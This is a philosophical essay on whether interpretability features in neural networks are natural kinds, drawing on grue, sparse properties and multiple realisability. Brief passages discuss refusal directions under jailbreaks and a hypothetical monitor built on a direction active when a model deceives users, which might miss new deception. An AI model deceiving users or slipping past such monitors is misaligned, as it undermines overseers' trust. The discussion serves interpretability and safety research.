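# Which Features of Neural Networks Count as Natural Kinds for Interpretability

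## What does it mean for a feature of a network to be a natural kind?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, produce their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up with, and a finished network is a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers therefore break it into smaller parts, which they usually call features, and try to work out what each one does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the idea that features are the fundamental components of neural networks as a core working assumption of the field.

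There are many ways to break up a network, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how best to carve one "at its joints", and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis with the wrong assumptions about the basic units is doomed. Carving at the joints is an old philosophical metaphor. Philosophers call the groupings that follow the joints natural kinds, and they have fairly demanding criteria for what counts as one.

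### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight (a connection strength set during training), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation.

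A layer with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose it receives the inputs 2 and 1. Neuron 1 has weights 1 and 1, so it outputs 2 + 1 = 3. Neuron 2 has weights 1 and −1, so it outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The layer's activations are (3, 1), which we can plot as a point with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis.

An analyst can also measure that point along directions other than the axes. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as one quantity. The direction halfway between the axes is (1, 1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives it a length of 1 so that different directions are comparable. Its value on this input is (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83. The value along a direction at angle θ from the first axis is 3 cos θ + sin θ, which is neuron 1's activation at 0 degrees, neuron 2's at 90 degrees, and a mixture of the two at every angle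 in between. So even a layer of two neurons has infinitely many candidate features, without counting nonlinear combinations such as the product of the two activations.

Some of these candidates are hard to tell apart. On this input, the direction (0.8, 0.6), at about 37 degrees, has the value 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, the same as neuron 1. The two also agree on (6, 2) and on every other point along the line from the origin through (3, 1). If all of an analyst's test inputs fell on that line, no number of them would distinguish the direction from the neuron. An input with activations (1, 3) would, because neuron 1 then has the value 1 and the direction has the value 2.6.

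Researchers began studying directions because single neurons were hard to explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Still, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. No operation does the same in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, so features there may lie along any direction.

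### What "feature" refers to

Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that researchers use the word "feature" in two apparently contradictory ways, sometimes within a single paper. An influential 2020 paper on image classifiers described features as things inside the network ("Features are connected by weights") but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are things in the picture. Philosophers of mind have long distinguished these as the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as the activation of a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as dog heads or fur.

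Some researchers study content, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. Others study the vehicle, such as whether one neuron or a direction across many carries the representation, and in which layer. The word "feature" is best kept for the vehicle, a candidate unit of explanation inside the network, and the content is what the feature represents. The distinction matters for natural kinds because dogs could be a natural kind in biology even if the direction that responds to them is an accident of one training run. An internal unit that behaves consistently could also represent something for which people have no word.

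A commenter on the post pointed to a subtler ambiguity, between features that researchers find by their local statistics and those they find by their effect on the whole computation. The working definition in Barez and colleagues' review requires a feature to meet both criteria. It defines a feature, for a given concept, as a geometric structure in activation space, most often a direction, that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to", the presence or expression of that concept. Its activation must indicate whether the concept is present, and raising or lowering it must change the network's behaviour. A neuron for "blue" would be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would shift the network's output towards or away from blue things.

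*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the causal claims that interpretability evidence can support, defines a feature far more permissively, as any subspace, meaning a direction or a flat sheet of several directions. Whether the subspace means anything is a separate empirical question. By that definition, every direction in the two-neuron layer is a feature. The review's definition admits fewer features, but it does not guarantee one per concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining certain requests. They note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure that does so, or capture all of how the model represents refusal. The review's definition also does not specify the range of inputs over which prediction and influence have to hold.

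### Testing by intervention

To show that a quantity is causally relevant, a researcher has to intervene on it, which means changing it and seeing what changes downstream. Three kinds of intervention are common. Ablation sets a quantity to zero or to its average. Setting neuron 1 to zero, for example, turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). Activation patching replaces a quantity with its value on another input, so if neuron 1 was 5 on a second prompt, the patched layer is (5, 1). Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activations, so adding two units of (1, 1)/√2 to (3, 1) gives about (4.41, 2.41).

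In each case the rest of the network then runs as usual. For patching, Barez and colleagues write the effect as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x[S ← h̃]))

where f is the network, x the input, S the parts that the researcher replaces, h̃ the substitute values, and M a score computed from the output, such as how strongly the network favours the right answer. If s is near zero, replacing S made little difference on that input.

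Researchers have to choose units before they can intervene on them, which limits what an intervention can show about whether those units are the right ones. Ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (3, 1) subtracts 2 from each neuron and leaves (1, −1). Adding one unit to neuron 1 raises the activation along the direction 37 degrees from that neuron's axis by 0.8. If neuron 1 drives some behaviour, pushing along the 37-degree direction will usually affect that behaviour too, so a researcher who tested only the direction would get a positive result. Testing for causal relevance can rule out quantities that don't affect the rest of the network, but it can't by itself select one of several overlapping candidates.

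Joshi and colleagues make a related point about the limits of such evidence. If activations in a layer correlate with refusal, then refusal is decodable (predictable) from that layer, but an earlier layer could be driving both. If changing the activations produces refusals, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the finding will hold for new types of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). A structure can therefore satisfy the working definition on the inputs in an experiment and be useless on others.

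### The inference test

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real structure, so that what someone learns from some members holds for others. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold, about 1,064 °C, can expect the same of every other pure sample. All gold atoms have 79 protons, which determines much of how they behave. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts useful categories of this sort with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Members of this class need have nothing else in common, so cutting one open doesn't show what is inside the others.

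"Natural" is a slightly misleading label here. The encyclopedia notes that many philosophers accept natural kinds of artefact, and its examples include hand axes and canoes. So the fact that people build neural networks is no reason to deny that the networks contain natural kinds.

The best-known failure of the inference test comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and *Naturalness* (Taylor, 2024) gives a compact version. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and observed after t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the first emerald observed after t would be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is. Nobody would expect it to be blue, but the observations so far do not explain why.

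For an analyst whose test inputs all lie on one line, neuron 1 and the 37-degree direction are like "green" and "grue". Both fit the observations equally well, but they differ on inputs nobody has tried. Goodman's answer to his riddle was that people have a history of projecting the word "green" to new cases and no such history with "grue". This doesn't help much with a newly trained network, because no one has a long record of successful predictions in terms of any one direction in it, and neither candidate looks stranger than the other.

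The encyclopedia's discussion of psychological testing suggests a more practical check. If psychologists define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure it, so its success is not evidence that intelligence is a real kind. To treat intelligence as a real kind, they need it to have properties that the test does not measure. Similarly, if a researcher fits a direction to separate refusals from compliant answers, its success on the fitting data is not evidence of a natural kind. If the direction also predicts refusal in a language absent from that data, or if removing it disrupts refusals that were not used to define it, there is some reason to think the grouping is more than a label. Philosophers disagree about whether a grouping passes such tests because of a shared essence, a causal mechanism that holds a cluster of properties together, or something looser.

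### Abundant and sparse properties

Metaphysicians describe green and grue as different kinds of property. On the abundant conception, there is a property for almost every possible description. Taylor's example is a neutrino, which has half a unit of spin and a tiny rest mass, but also belongs to the set of neutrinos and tigers and has a name that someone coined in 1933. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if properties are just sets, anything shares infinitely many of them with other things, and not all of these mark objective similarities. Even twenty prompts have 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million, and each subset corresponds to an abundant property of prompts.

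Sparse properties are the privileged few that ground real similarities and causal powers. Spin and mass are sparse, unlike the property of having a name from 1933. Philosophers who accept the distinction hold that this privilege is objective and does not depend on anyone's interests. Taylor sets out several roles they give sparse properties, including grounding similarity and causal powers. On this view, sparse properties also appear in laws and scientific explanations, and they are the right ones to generalise over, which is the realist's answer to grue. Finally, they are supposed to form a minimal base from which everything else follows. This last role fits poorly with the others, since biology and psychology seem to explain things well without going down to the base. Jonathan Schaffer has argued for dropping it.

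As Taylor remarks, natural kinds and sparse properties play much the same role in inquiry, and the two ideas are easy to combine for networks. Joshi and colleagues' subspaces are features in an abundant sense. Interpretability researchers want a sparse subset of them, containing features that make two inputs really alike for the network when both activate them, and that explain what the network does next.

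"Sparse" has another meaning in machine learning, where a description of activations is sparse if only a few of its units are active on any one input. This is the sense in "sparse autoencoder", a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. "Rarely active" is a safer phrase for this sense, because neither sense implies the other, and a method that finds rarely active units has not necessarily found privileged ones. A unit that is active on three unrelated sentences in a million is rarely active, but it is as gerrymandered as grue. Conversely, mass is sparse in the philosophical sense if any property is, yet every stone has it all the time.

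### What depends on the answer

Within one network, a feature groups the inputs on which it is active. Across networks, researchers group corresponding features under one name, such as "curve detectors" in different image classifiers. Calling a feature a natural kind means that findings about some members of such a group carry over to the rest. Grouping features across networks raises the possibility of multiple realisability, in which relevantly different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property. For example, two networks might detect curves with quite different weights.

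Results on new inputs are mixed. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions extracted from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, and that no error appears when a direction stops working. An explanation that researchers have validated at one point in a model's training may also not apply at another point.

Some findings have generalized better, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) singles out induction heads as an example. These are components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to be predicted next, so that after "A B C A B" they favour "C". The paper suggests that induction heads did comparatively well partly because researchers described them in terms of the word sequences that models process, rather than human concepts fixed in advance.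 It also points out that models are trained to predict the next word, and copying from earlier text is an obvious way to do that. Researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to a model's wider ability to learn from its prompt.

Whether a feature is a natural kind matters in practice, for example in a safety audit. Suppose a team finds a direction in one model that is active when the model deceives its users, and builds a monitor on it. If the direction belongs to a natural kind, the team can reasonably expect the monitor to work on conversations unlike those it studied, and can look for a counterpart in the next model. If the direction is closer to grue, the monitor may pass every test so far and still miss a new type of deception. The team therefore needs to know which features, if any, support generalizing to new conversations and models, and whether to look for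 them among single neurons and weights or among larger structures.

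## Are sparse properties found at every level or only the lowest?

A researcher who wants the sparse subset of a network's features has to decide where to look. One option is to look only at the smallest parts, since everything else about the network follows from them. Metaphysicians have debated the same option for nature as a whole. Schaffer's *Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties* (*Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*, 2004) distinguishes the fundamental conception, on which only fundamental properties are sparse, from the scientific conception, on which the sparse properties are all those used by the sciences, including chemistry, biology and psychology. Schaffer argues for the scientific conception.

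### Why Armstrong and Lewis wanted sparse properties

The philosopher David Armstrong argued in 1978 that things resemble each other because they literally share something, which he called a universal. Two round coins share roundness, which is wholly present in each. But as Sider (1995) explains in *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness*, Armstrong admits a universal only if having it makes things genuinely similar. Having a mass of eight grams meets this condition. "Not round" does not, since a cube and a cloud are both not round and need not be alike in any way. "Either round or five grams in mass" also fails, because a cannonball and a five-gram cube both satisfy it. Armstrong left it to "total science" to discover which genuine similarities there are.

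David Lewis wanted the same distinction but was undecided about universals. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) treats a property as a class of things, actual or merely possible. Properties in this sense are abundant. They "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well", so they can't by themselves capture resemblance or causal powers. Lewis therefore picks out an elite minority, the natural properties, to capture them.

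This minority is also meant to provide a minimal basis for describing the world completely, which Lewis takes to be the guiding idea of Armstrong's theory of universals. The basis would be like the primitive vocabulary of a language in which one could say everything. It should leave out any universal that merely repeats what others supply. Yet Armstrong accepted golden-and-round, which is redundant if there are already universals for golden and for round. Lewis explains that if the world were infinitely complex, there might be no way to cut the list down to a minimum, and a redundant list would be better than an incomplete one.

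### Similarity, causality and minimality

Schaffer calls these roles similarity, causality and minimality, and argues that they are in tension. The tension can be illustrated with a quark, a proton and a kazoo.

A quark has no smaller parts, as far as physicists know, and its charge is sparse on both conceptions. Being a proton is sparse on the scientific conception, because physicists and chemists use it to explain a great deal, but not on the fundamental one, because a proton is just three quarks of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. The stiffness of a kazoo's membrane, which helps to explain its sound, is also sparse only on the scientific conception. The property of being either a quark or a kazoo is sparse on neither. Gómez Sánchez makes a similar distinction in *Naturalness by Law*, where "electron" and "red" each capture a way things can resemble one another, but "electron or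 red" doesn't.

Suppose one kazoo is tin with a waxed-paper membrane, and another is plastic with a thin-film membrane of the same stiffness and mass. They buzz alike, and this resemblance is objective. But comparing them particle by particle would reveal mostly differences, and the particles in a brick also have the properties that the kazoos' particles share, such as charge. So the lowest-level properties don't seem to ground this similarity.

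Properties at the lowest level seem no better suited than higher-level ones to explain causation. If someone replaced the waxed paper with a film of the same stiffness, the buzz would stay the same, but a much stiffer material would change it. The sound depends on the stiffness, and the particular atoms matter only because they produce that stiffness.

Minimality, by contrast, favors restricting sparse properties to the lowest level. A complete description of every quark and electron, including their arrangement, already determines which things are protons and how stiff each membrane is. Sider makes this point about water, arguing that once we have described the most fundamental properties of things, saying that some of them are H₂O molecules adds nothing. A list of properties drawn from all the sciences must therefore contain redundancies.

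One answer is that two kinds of sparse property coexist, with scientific properties accounting for similarity and causality and fundamental ones providing the minimal base. Other philosophers have explored similar divisions. Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, is sympathetic to the idea that no one conception can play every role, and uses sparse properties only to explain similarity. Frugé (2024), in *Joints and Basic Ways*, separates joints, the unified properties that trace the world's structure, from basic ways, the independent properties that give rise to all others. Dorr and Hawthorne (2013), in *Naturalness*, suggest settling such questions by listing everything that Lewis claims natural properties do and asking how much of it any single ranking of properties can satisfy. The coexistence view implies that two rankings are needed.

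### Worlds without a lowest level

Schaffer goes further than coexistence and doubts that minimality belongs on the list at all. His argument starts from the possibility that nature has no lowest level. Sider describes such a world, taken from Armstrong, and calls it "Onion". Each property of a thing there is a combination of spatial relations and the properties of smaller parts, which are themselves combinations, and so on without end. Sider sees no contradiction in this and thinks it could even be true of our own world. Physicists once took atoms to be the smallest bits of matter, then found protons, neutrons and electrons inside them, and later quarks inside the protons and neutrons.

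Things in Onion, a world with no lowest level, could still resemble each other and have effects. If similarity and causality require sparse properties, then Onion has sparse properties that don't form a minimal base. So sparse properties don't have to come from a lowest level, and minimality can't be part of what makes a property sparse. Schaffer replaces minimality with primacy, which requires that other truths rest on the sparse properties but not that the list of them be as short as possible. Green can meet this requirement, but grue doesn't, because the fact that an emerald is grue rests on its colour and on when someone observed it.

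Not everyone accepts that Onion is possible. Sider reports that the philosopher D. H. Mellor allowed infinite complexity but not endless complexity. A line made of infinitely many points is infinitely complex, but the points are its smallest parts. If the line has no points and every part of it has smaller parts, its complexity is endless. Only endless complexity would leave nature without a lowest level. Armstrong retreated to the claim that endless complexity might be true for all we know. Schaffer's earlier article *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003) defends the possibility.

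Taylor notes that philosophers usually hold that a sparse property is sparse in every possible world. It would be odd if that status depended on whether matter happens to have a lowest level. This counts against another possible reply from a critic, that what matters is our own world, which may well have a lowest level.

### The case for the lowest level

Lewis answered the complaint that he neglected chemistry and biology by saying that naturalness comes in degrees. Only fundamental properties are perfectly natural, and he expected physics to play the central part in finding them. But being metallic can be fairly natural even if no single universal corresponds to it, because metallic things instantiate universals from a close-knit family. Sider ranks having unit negative charge as more natural than being H₂O, and being H₂O as more natural than being red. On this view, a kazoo's stiffness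 is natural enough to appear in good explanations, though less natural than charge.

Lewis also proposed measuring how natural a property is by its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties. The shorter and simpler the definition, the more natural the property. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, if adjacency and charge were perfectly natural, being adjacent to something charged would be more natural than being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged.

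Sider found several problems with this measure. Many properties, perhaps including green and grue, may have only infinitely long definitions in the terms of physics, so they would be equally natural. The length of a definition also depends on the logical vocabulary, and it is unclear how heavily to penalise the word "or". Onion has no perfectly natural properties of things from which to build definitions, so almost all properties there would be equally natural.

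Schaffer has challenged Sider with cases like the two kazoos. "Moore has hands" is true in a world of particles, but it could also have been true in a world of fields, so no statement about particles can give the general condition for its truth. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, replies with a functional definition: something is a hand if it has some property that plays a certain causal role. This definition doesn't mention particles, so it can also be true of fields. If it works, a philosopher can recognise only fundamental properties as privileged and still allow that hands could be made of very different materials.

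Sider concedes that he has no "entirely happy answers" to some of the remaining difficulties. His account of causal roles depends on laws, and his account of laws depends on natural properties. With the resources he allows himself, he can't define natural properties in general without listing the actual ones or going in a circle. The functional definition also gives only the conditions for something to be a hand, but two hands made of different materials would still resemble each other in a respect that is not on the fundamental list. Sider would have to treat that respect as natural only to a degree, which brings back the problem of measuring degrees.

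The scientific conception also has a weakness, because scientists may use a category for reasons other than its matching the structure of the world. Taylor surveys several versions of this worry. Angela Potochnik argues that idealisation is everywhere in science, including physics. If she is right, most laws relate idealised categories such as frictionless planes, which are arguably not sparse. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender allow the laws of a science to use a stipulated set of kinds, which scientists may choose for practical reasons. Taylor's own proposal supplements Lewis's naturalness with a second kind of naturalness, which is relative to an activity and depends on how salient and versatile a category is in that activity. So a category's success in a science is some evidence that it is sparse, but that success may have other explanations.

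### Applying the arguments to a network

The argument from endless complexity does not apply to a trained network. A network's weights and architecture determine its computation for every input. This description isn't strictly minimal, since different weights can produce exactly the same function, but it is finite and complete. The fundamental conception is therefore easier to defend here than in physics. Sider's worry about infinite definitions doesn't apply either, because a finite list of coefficients can define any direction in a layer.

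Lewis's measure still gives poor results. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where one direction controls refusal, specifying that direction takes 1,000 coefficients. Specifying a random direction takes just as many, so the two definitions are equally long. The average of all the neurons has a much shorter definition, "add them up and divide by 1,000", so it would rank above both even if it barely influenced what the network does.

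The arguments from similarity and causality do carry over. If the earlier layer of two neurons with activations (3, 1) connects to the rest of the network only through one neuron in the next layer, with weights 1 and 1, that neuron receives 3 + 1 = 4. It also receives 4 from an input that produces the activations (1, 3), so everything downstream is the same for both inputs. This is an objective similarity between them, and it corresponds to their shared value of 4/√2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The weights don't distinguish these two inputs from others, since they are the same for every input, and the activations of the individual neurons don't match.

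Interventions give the same result. Changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) alters both neurons but has no effect downstream, whereas changing it to (4, 1) alters only one neuron but raises the total to 5. The output depends on the total, just as the kazoo's buzz depends on stiffness. This leaves open whether the total causes anything that the two neurons do not.

Schaffer's scientific conception allows sparse higher-level properties to depend completely on lower-level ones. A defender of the lowest level can correctly reply that the direction matters only because the next neuron's weights are 1 and 1, and that anyone with the full list of weights could have worked this out. But this shows only that the direction depends on the weights, and the dispute is over whether such dependence stops a property from being sparse.

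The reply does show that the argument supports only some directions. If the next neuron has weights of 1 and −1, activity along (1, −1)/√2 affects it and activity along (1, 1)/√2 does not. But in a real network, thousands of later neurons may receive a layer's output, and each neuron's weights determine a direction that affects it, so the argument leaves many candidates. A direction also doesn't become sparse because a safety team finds it convenient to monitor. The team's interest in deception explains why they looked for the direction, but the rest of the network might not depend on it.

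### Weights and the chips that store them

Weights are the lowest level of a neural network's calculation, but there are physical levels below them. A computer can store a weight of 0.1 in several ways. The usual 32-bit format rounds it to about 0.1000000015, and two common 16-bit formats round it to about 0.09998 and 0.10010. Some memory chips hold the digits as electric charges on tiny capacitors, and others hold them as the on or off states of small groups of transistors. Many different arrangements of matter can therefore realize a weight of 0.1, much as many different arrangements can make up a hand.

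If only fundamental properties are sparse, then neither weights nor directions are sparse, and researchers should explain a chatbot by the electrons in its hardware. Few interpretability researchers would want to do that, because they couldn't then say why the same chatbot gives much the same answers on two quite different chips. The obvious reason is that both chips store the same weights and the answers depend on those weights. This explanation relies on similarity and causality, so a researcher who accepts weights on these grounds needs some further reason to reject higher-level properties such as directions.

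Weights are a reasonable candidate for the lowest level. The best argument for stopping there is probably that weights determine the calculation exactly, while an explanation in terms of features usually accounts for it only approximately. Weights could therefore be called fundamental relative to the calculation, even though they are not fundamental in physics.

A list of weights, like an explanation in terms of features, predicts what the hardware does only approximately, though its errors are small. Converting a network to a 16-bit format changes most of its weights slightly, and engineers still regard the result as the same model. Even when two chips store identical weights, they may add the products of weights and inputs in a different order, and rounding can then change the sum. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.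 Explanations in terms of features typically have much larger errors, which may be enough to disqualify a particular feature, but researchers have to measure the errors to find out.

### Two meanings of "level"

"Level" has two meanings that are easy to confuse when describing a direction as higher-level than a neuron. One is level of organisation, which concerns parts and wholes. For example, quarks make up protons, and protons help make up atoms. In a network, neurons make up circuits (connected groups that perform a task together), and circuits make up the model.

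In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A cash register's task is addition. Its algorithm might be to add the digits column by column and carry the tens, and its implementation might be gears or transistors. The gears are parts of the machine but not of the carrying rule, because Marr's levels are three ways of describing the same machine, and none describes something larger than the others do.

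A direction is not really at a higher level of organisation than a neuron. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both draw on the same two neurons, whereas two protons each have their own quarks. We can also describe a neuron as a combination of directions just as easily as we can describe a direction as a combination of neurons. For example, when the activations are (3, 1), the values along these directions are 4/√2 and 2/√2. Adding those values and dividing by √2 gives 3, which is the activation of neuron 1.

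A direction is also no more abstract than a neuron in the sense of leaving out more detail. If the direction measures the sum of two neurons' activations, a total of 4 is compatible with (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), but an activation of 3 in neuron 1 is likewise compatible with (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2). ReLU applies to each neuron separately, which makes neurons distinctive but does not put them at a lower level than directions.

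Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation makes better sense of the description. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot's algorithm checks whether a request is harmful, and that the value along one direction carries the result. The direction then belongs to the algorithm, and the activations of individual neurons belong to its implementation. But if a single neuron carried the result, that neuron would belong to the algorithm. To a chip designer, all the weights and neurons are part of the algorithm, and only the circuitry is implementation.

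Schaffer's levels, from physics through chemistry and biology to psychology, are mostly levels of organisation. His argument therefore applies most directly to circuits, which have neurons as parts. It can also apply to directions, because similarity and causality do not require one thing to be part of another. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) would have exactly the same effect on the neuron that adds the two numbers in each, even if a direction isn't a component of the network as a neuron is.

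## What does multiple realisability show about higher-level kinds?

The stiffness of a kazoo's membrane is multiply realisable because different lower-level arrangements, called realisers, can produce it, such as waxed paper and plastic film. Schaffer used such cases to argue for sparse properties above the lowest level. Other philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion, that a category that includes both waxed paper and plastic may not be a real kind if the two have little in common.

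Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, contrasts memory with water. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, but humans have memories because of the hippocampus, and bees have them because of very different structures called mushroom bodies. The debate began with minds. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain and hunger are like memory, since mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in pain but are unlikely to share a type of brain state. Jerry Fodor then extended the argument from psychology to the other "special sciences", meaning every science except basic physics.

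### Fodor's argument from money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, takes his main example from economics. Gresham's law is the generalization that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the cheaper coin and hoard the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, and people have made those with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

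1. The laws of a special science are about kinds such as monetary exchange.
2. The physical realisers of such a kind form a wild disjunction. To describe them all in physical terms, one would have to say "an event of type P₁, or P₂, or P₃" and so on, through a list with no unifying principle.
3. A wild disjunction is not a physical kind.
4. Reducing a special science to physics requires matching each of its kinds, by law, with a physical kind.
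5. So the special sciences do not reduce to physics.

Fodor accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. He denies only that the grouping "monetary exchange" corresponds to any grouping that physicists use. Similarly, every refusal by a chatbot is a calculation with weights, but it doesn't follow that all refusals in all chatbots involve one type of calculation.

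The third premise rests on Fodor's view that kinds are the groupings that appear in a science's laws. He argues that joining laws with "or" does not produce another law. For example, he counts it as a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and as another that friction causes heat. He does not count the combined claim that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate production or heat. The combined claim is true, but testing it on plants would give no evidence about friction.

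An economist could try to save the reduction by treating money made of each material as a separate kind. Fodor replies that this would replace the generalizations economists want, such as Gresham's law, with an endless list of what happens with wampum, with dollar bills, and so on. He would rather keep the broad category and accept that its laws have exceptions, which a lower-level science can explain. He doesn't claim to have proved any of this, and he allows that monetary exchanges could turn out to match a physical kind, though he thinks that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

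### Kim's reply

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) grants that realisers can be wildly different and uses this against Fodor. His main example is jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose gemmologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

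Ignoring this would make generalizations far too easy to confirm. Every piece of gold tested so far conducts electricity, so each also fits the generalization "everything that is gold or rubber conducts electricity". If the tests confirmed that generalization, they would also confirm that rubber conducts electricity, which follows from it. The problem arises when the things joined by "or" are not alike in the relevant way. Using "or" does not cause it, since we can describe emeralds as "African or non-African emeralds" and still expect what we learn from some to hold for the rest.

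Kim thinks that pain may be like jade, which is really two different minerals. Suppose one type of brain state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If these states are too varied to form a physical kind, then pain, which occurs exactly when one of them does, seems just as varied. Calling them all "pain" doesn't make them more alike. If psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this is because of how human brains are wired. According to Kim, they shouldn't expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently.

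He supports the analogy with two principles, that scientific kinds group things by their causal powers and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. So pains with different realisers belong to different kinds. Psychology would then split into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on, just as there is no theory of jade beyond the theories of jadeite and nephrite. By the same reasoning, "curve detector" might be one label for several unrelated things in different image classifiers.

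Kim's example of jade shows that inference from one realiser to another can fail. To show that it must fail, Kim would need realisers that differ in the effects at issue, but different structures can share some effects. Fodor had already made this point in 1974, arguing that any two things, however physically different, share indefinitely many properties, some of which may support laws.

Fodor gave Kim a similar answer in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). He took it as an observed fact that very varied physical processes produce stable higher-level regularities, and admitted that he did not know why. Loewer (2009) takes the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question in that reply. Fodor's reply is incomplete, because the success of some higher-level categories is not evidence for any particular one. Psychologists who have studied only humans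 have no more evidence about Martians than the gemmologists had about nephrite. But Kim can't settle the matter by pointing out that Martians are wired differently, since different wiring might still produce the same anxiety.

### Does reduction require matching kinds?

Others have rejected Fodor's fourth premise. Polger reports that several people, including the philosopher Elliott Sober in 1999, denied that a reduction has to identify the kinds of one science with those of another. In principle, a physicist could explain each monetary exchange from its physical details, without any physical kind that covers them all. The economist's explanation would apply to more cases, and the physicist's would give more detail about each. If explaining the cases one by one is enough for reduction, multiple realisability does not rule it out.

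Fodor and Kim disagree less about reduction than they appear to. Fodor writes that the main purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms that make events conform to the laws of the special sciences. Kim proposes "local reductions", which explain the psychology of one species, or one type of physical structure, at a time. He thinks Fodor in effect accepts these but declines to call them reductions.

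Whether a category reduces is therefore a separate question from whether it is a kind. Researchers might trace how each of two networks detects curves, weight by weight, and so reduce both detectors in the looser sense. They still wouldn't know whether a discovery about one detector applies to the other.

### When are two realisers really different?

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that one kind with many realisers may be incoherent. Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* presents the argument using corkscrews. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew remove corks by different means. Since their relevant causal powers differ, Shapiro puts them in different kinds, so "corkscrew" is not a single kind. Two waiter's corkscrews that differ only in color remove corks in the same way, so they are not different realisers. Neither pair is an example of a single kind with more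 than one realiser.

Shapiro also thinks such categories support few discoveries. According to Weiskopf, Shapiro regards "eyes are for seeing" as the only generalization about eyes as such, and it is true by definition. If Shapiro is right, "eye" resembles "intelligence" defined as whatever an IQ test measures.

Shapiro and Thomas Polger have since proposed demanding criteria for multiple realisation. Shapiro compares two mechanical watches, one slow and one fast because their springs differ slightly in length. This difference explains why the watches run at different rates, but both keep time in the same way. A digital watch, which has no spring or gears, keeps time in a different way.

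Polger's 2009 criteria for multiple realisation are more formal. One system of classification must group two things together, and another must separate them. The facts that separate them must be among those that led the first system to group them, which excludes the color of a corkscrew. Finally, the realisers must differ by more than the individual variation in the property they share, which excludes the slow and fast watches.

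These criteria disqualify some famous examples. In one, experimenters rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, which suggested that two types of brain tissue could realise vision. But sceptics reply, as Polger notes, that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the two groups had somewhat different abilities, and the tissue involved was more alike than it had seemed.

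### Weiskopf's defence of functional kinds

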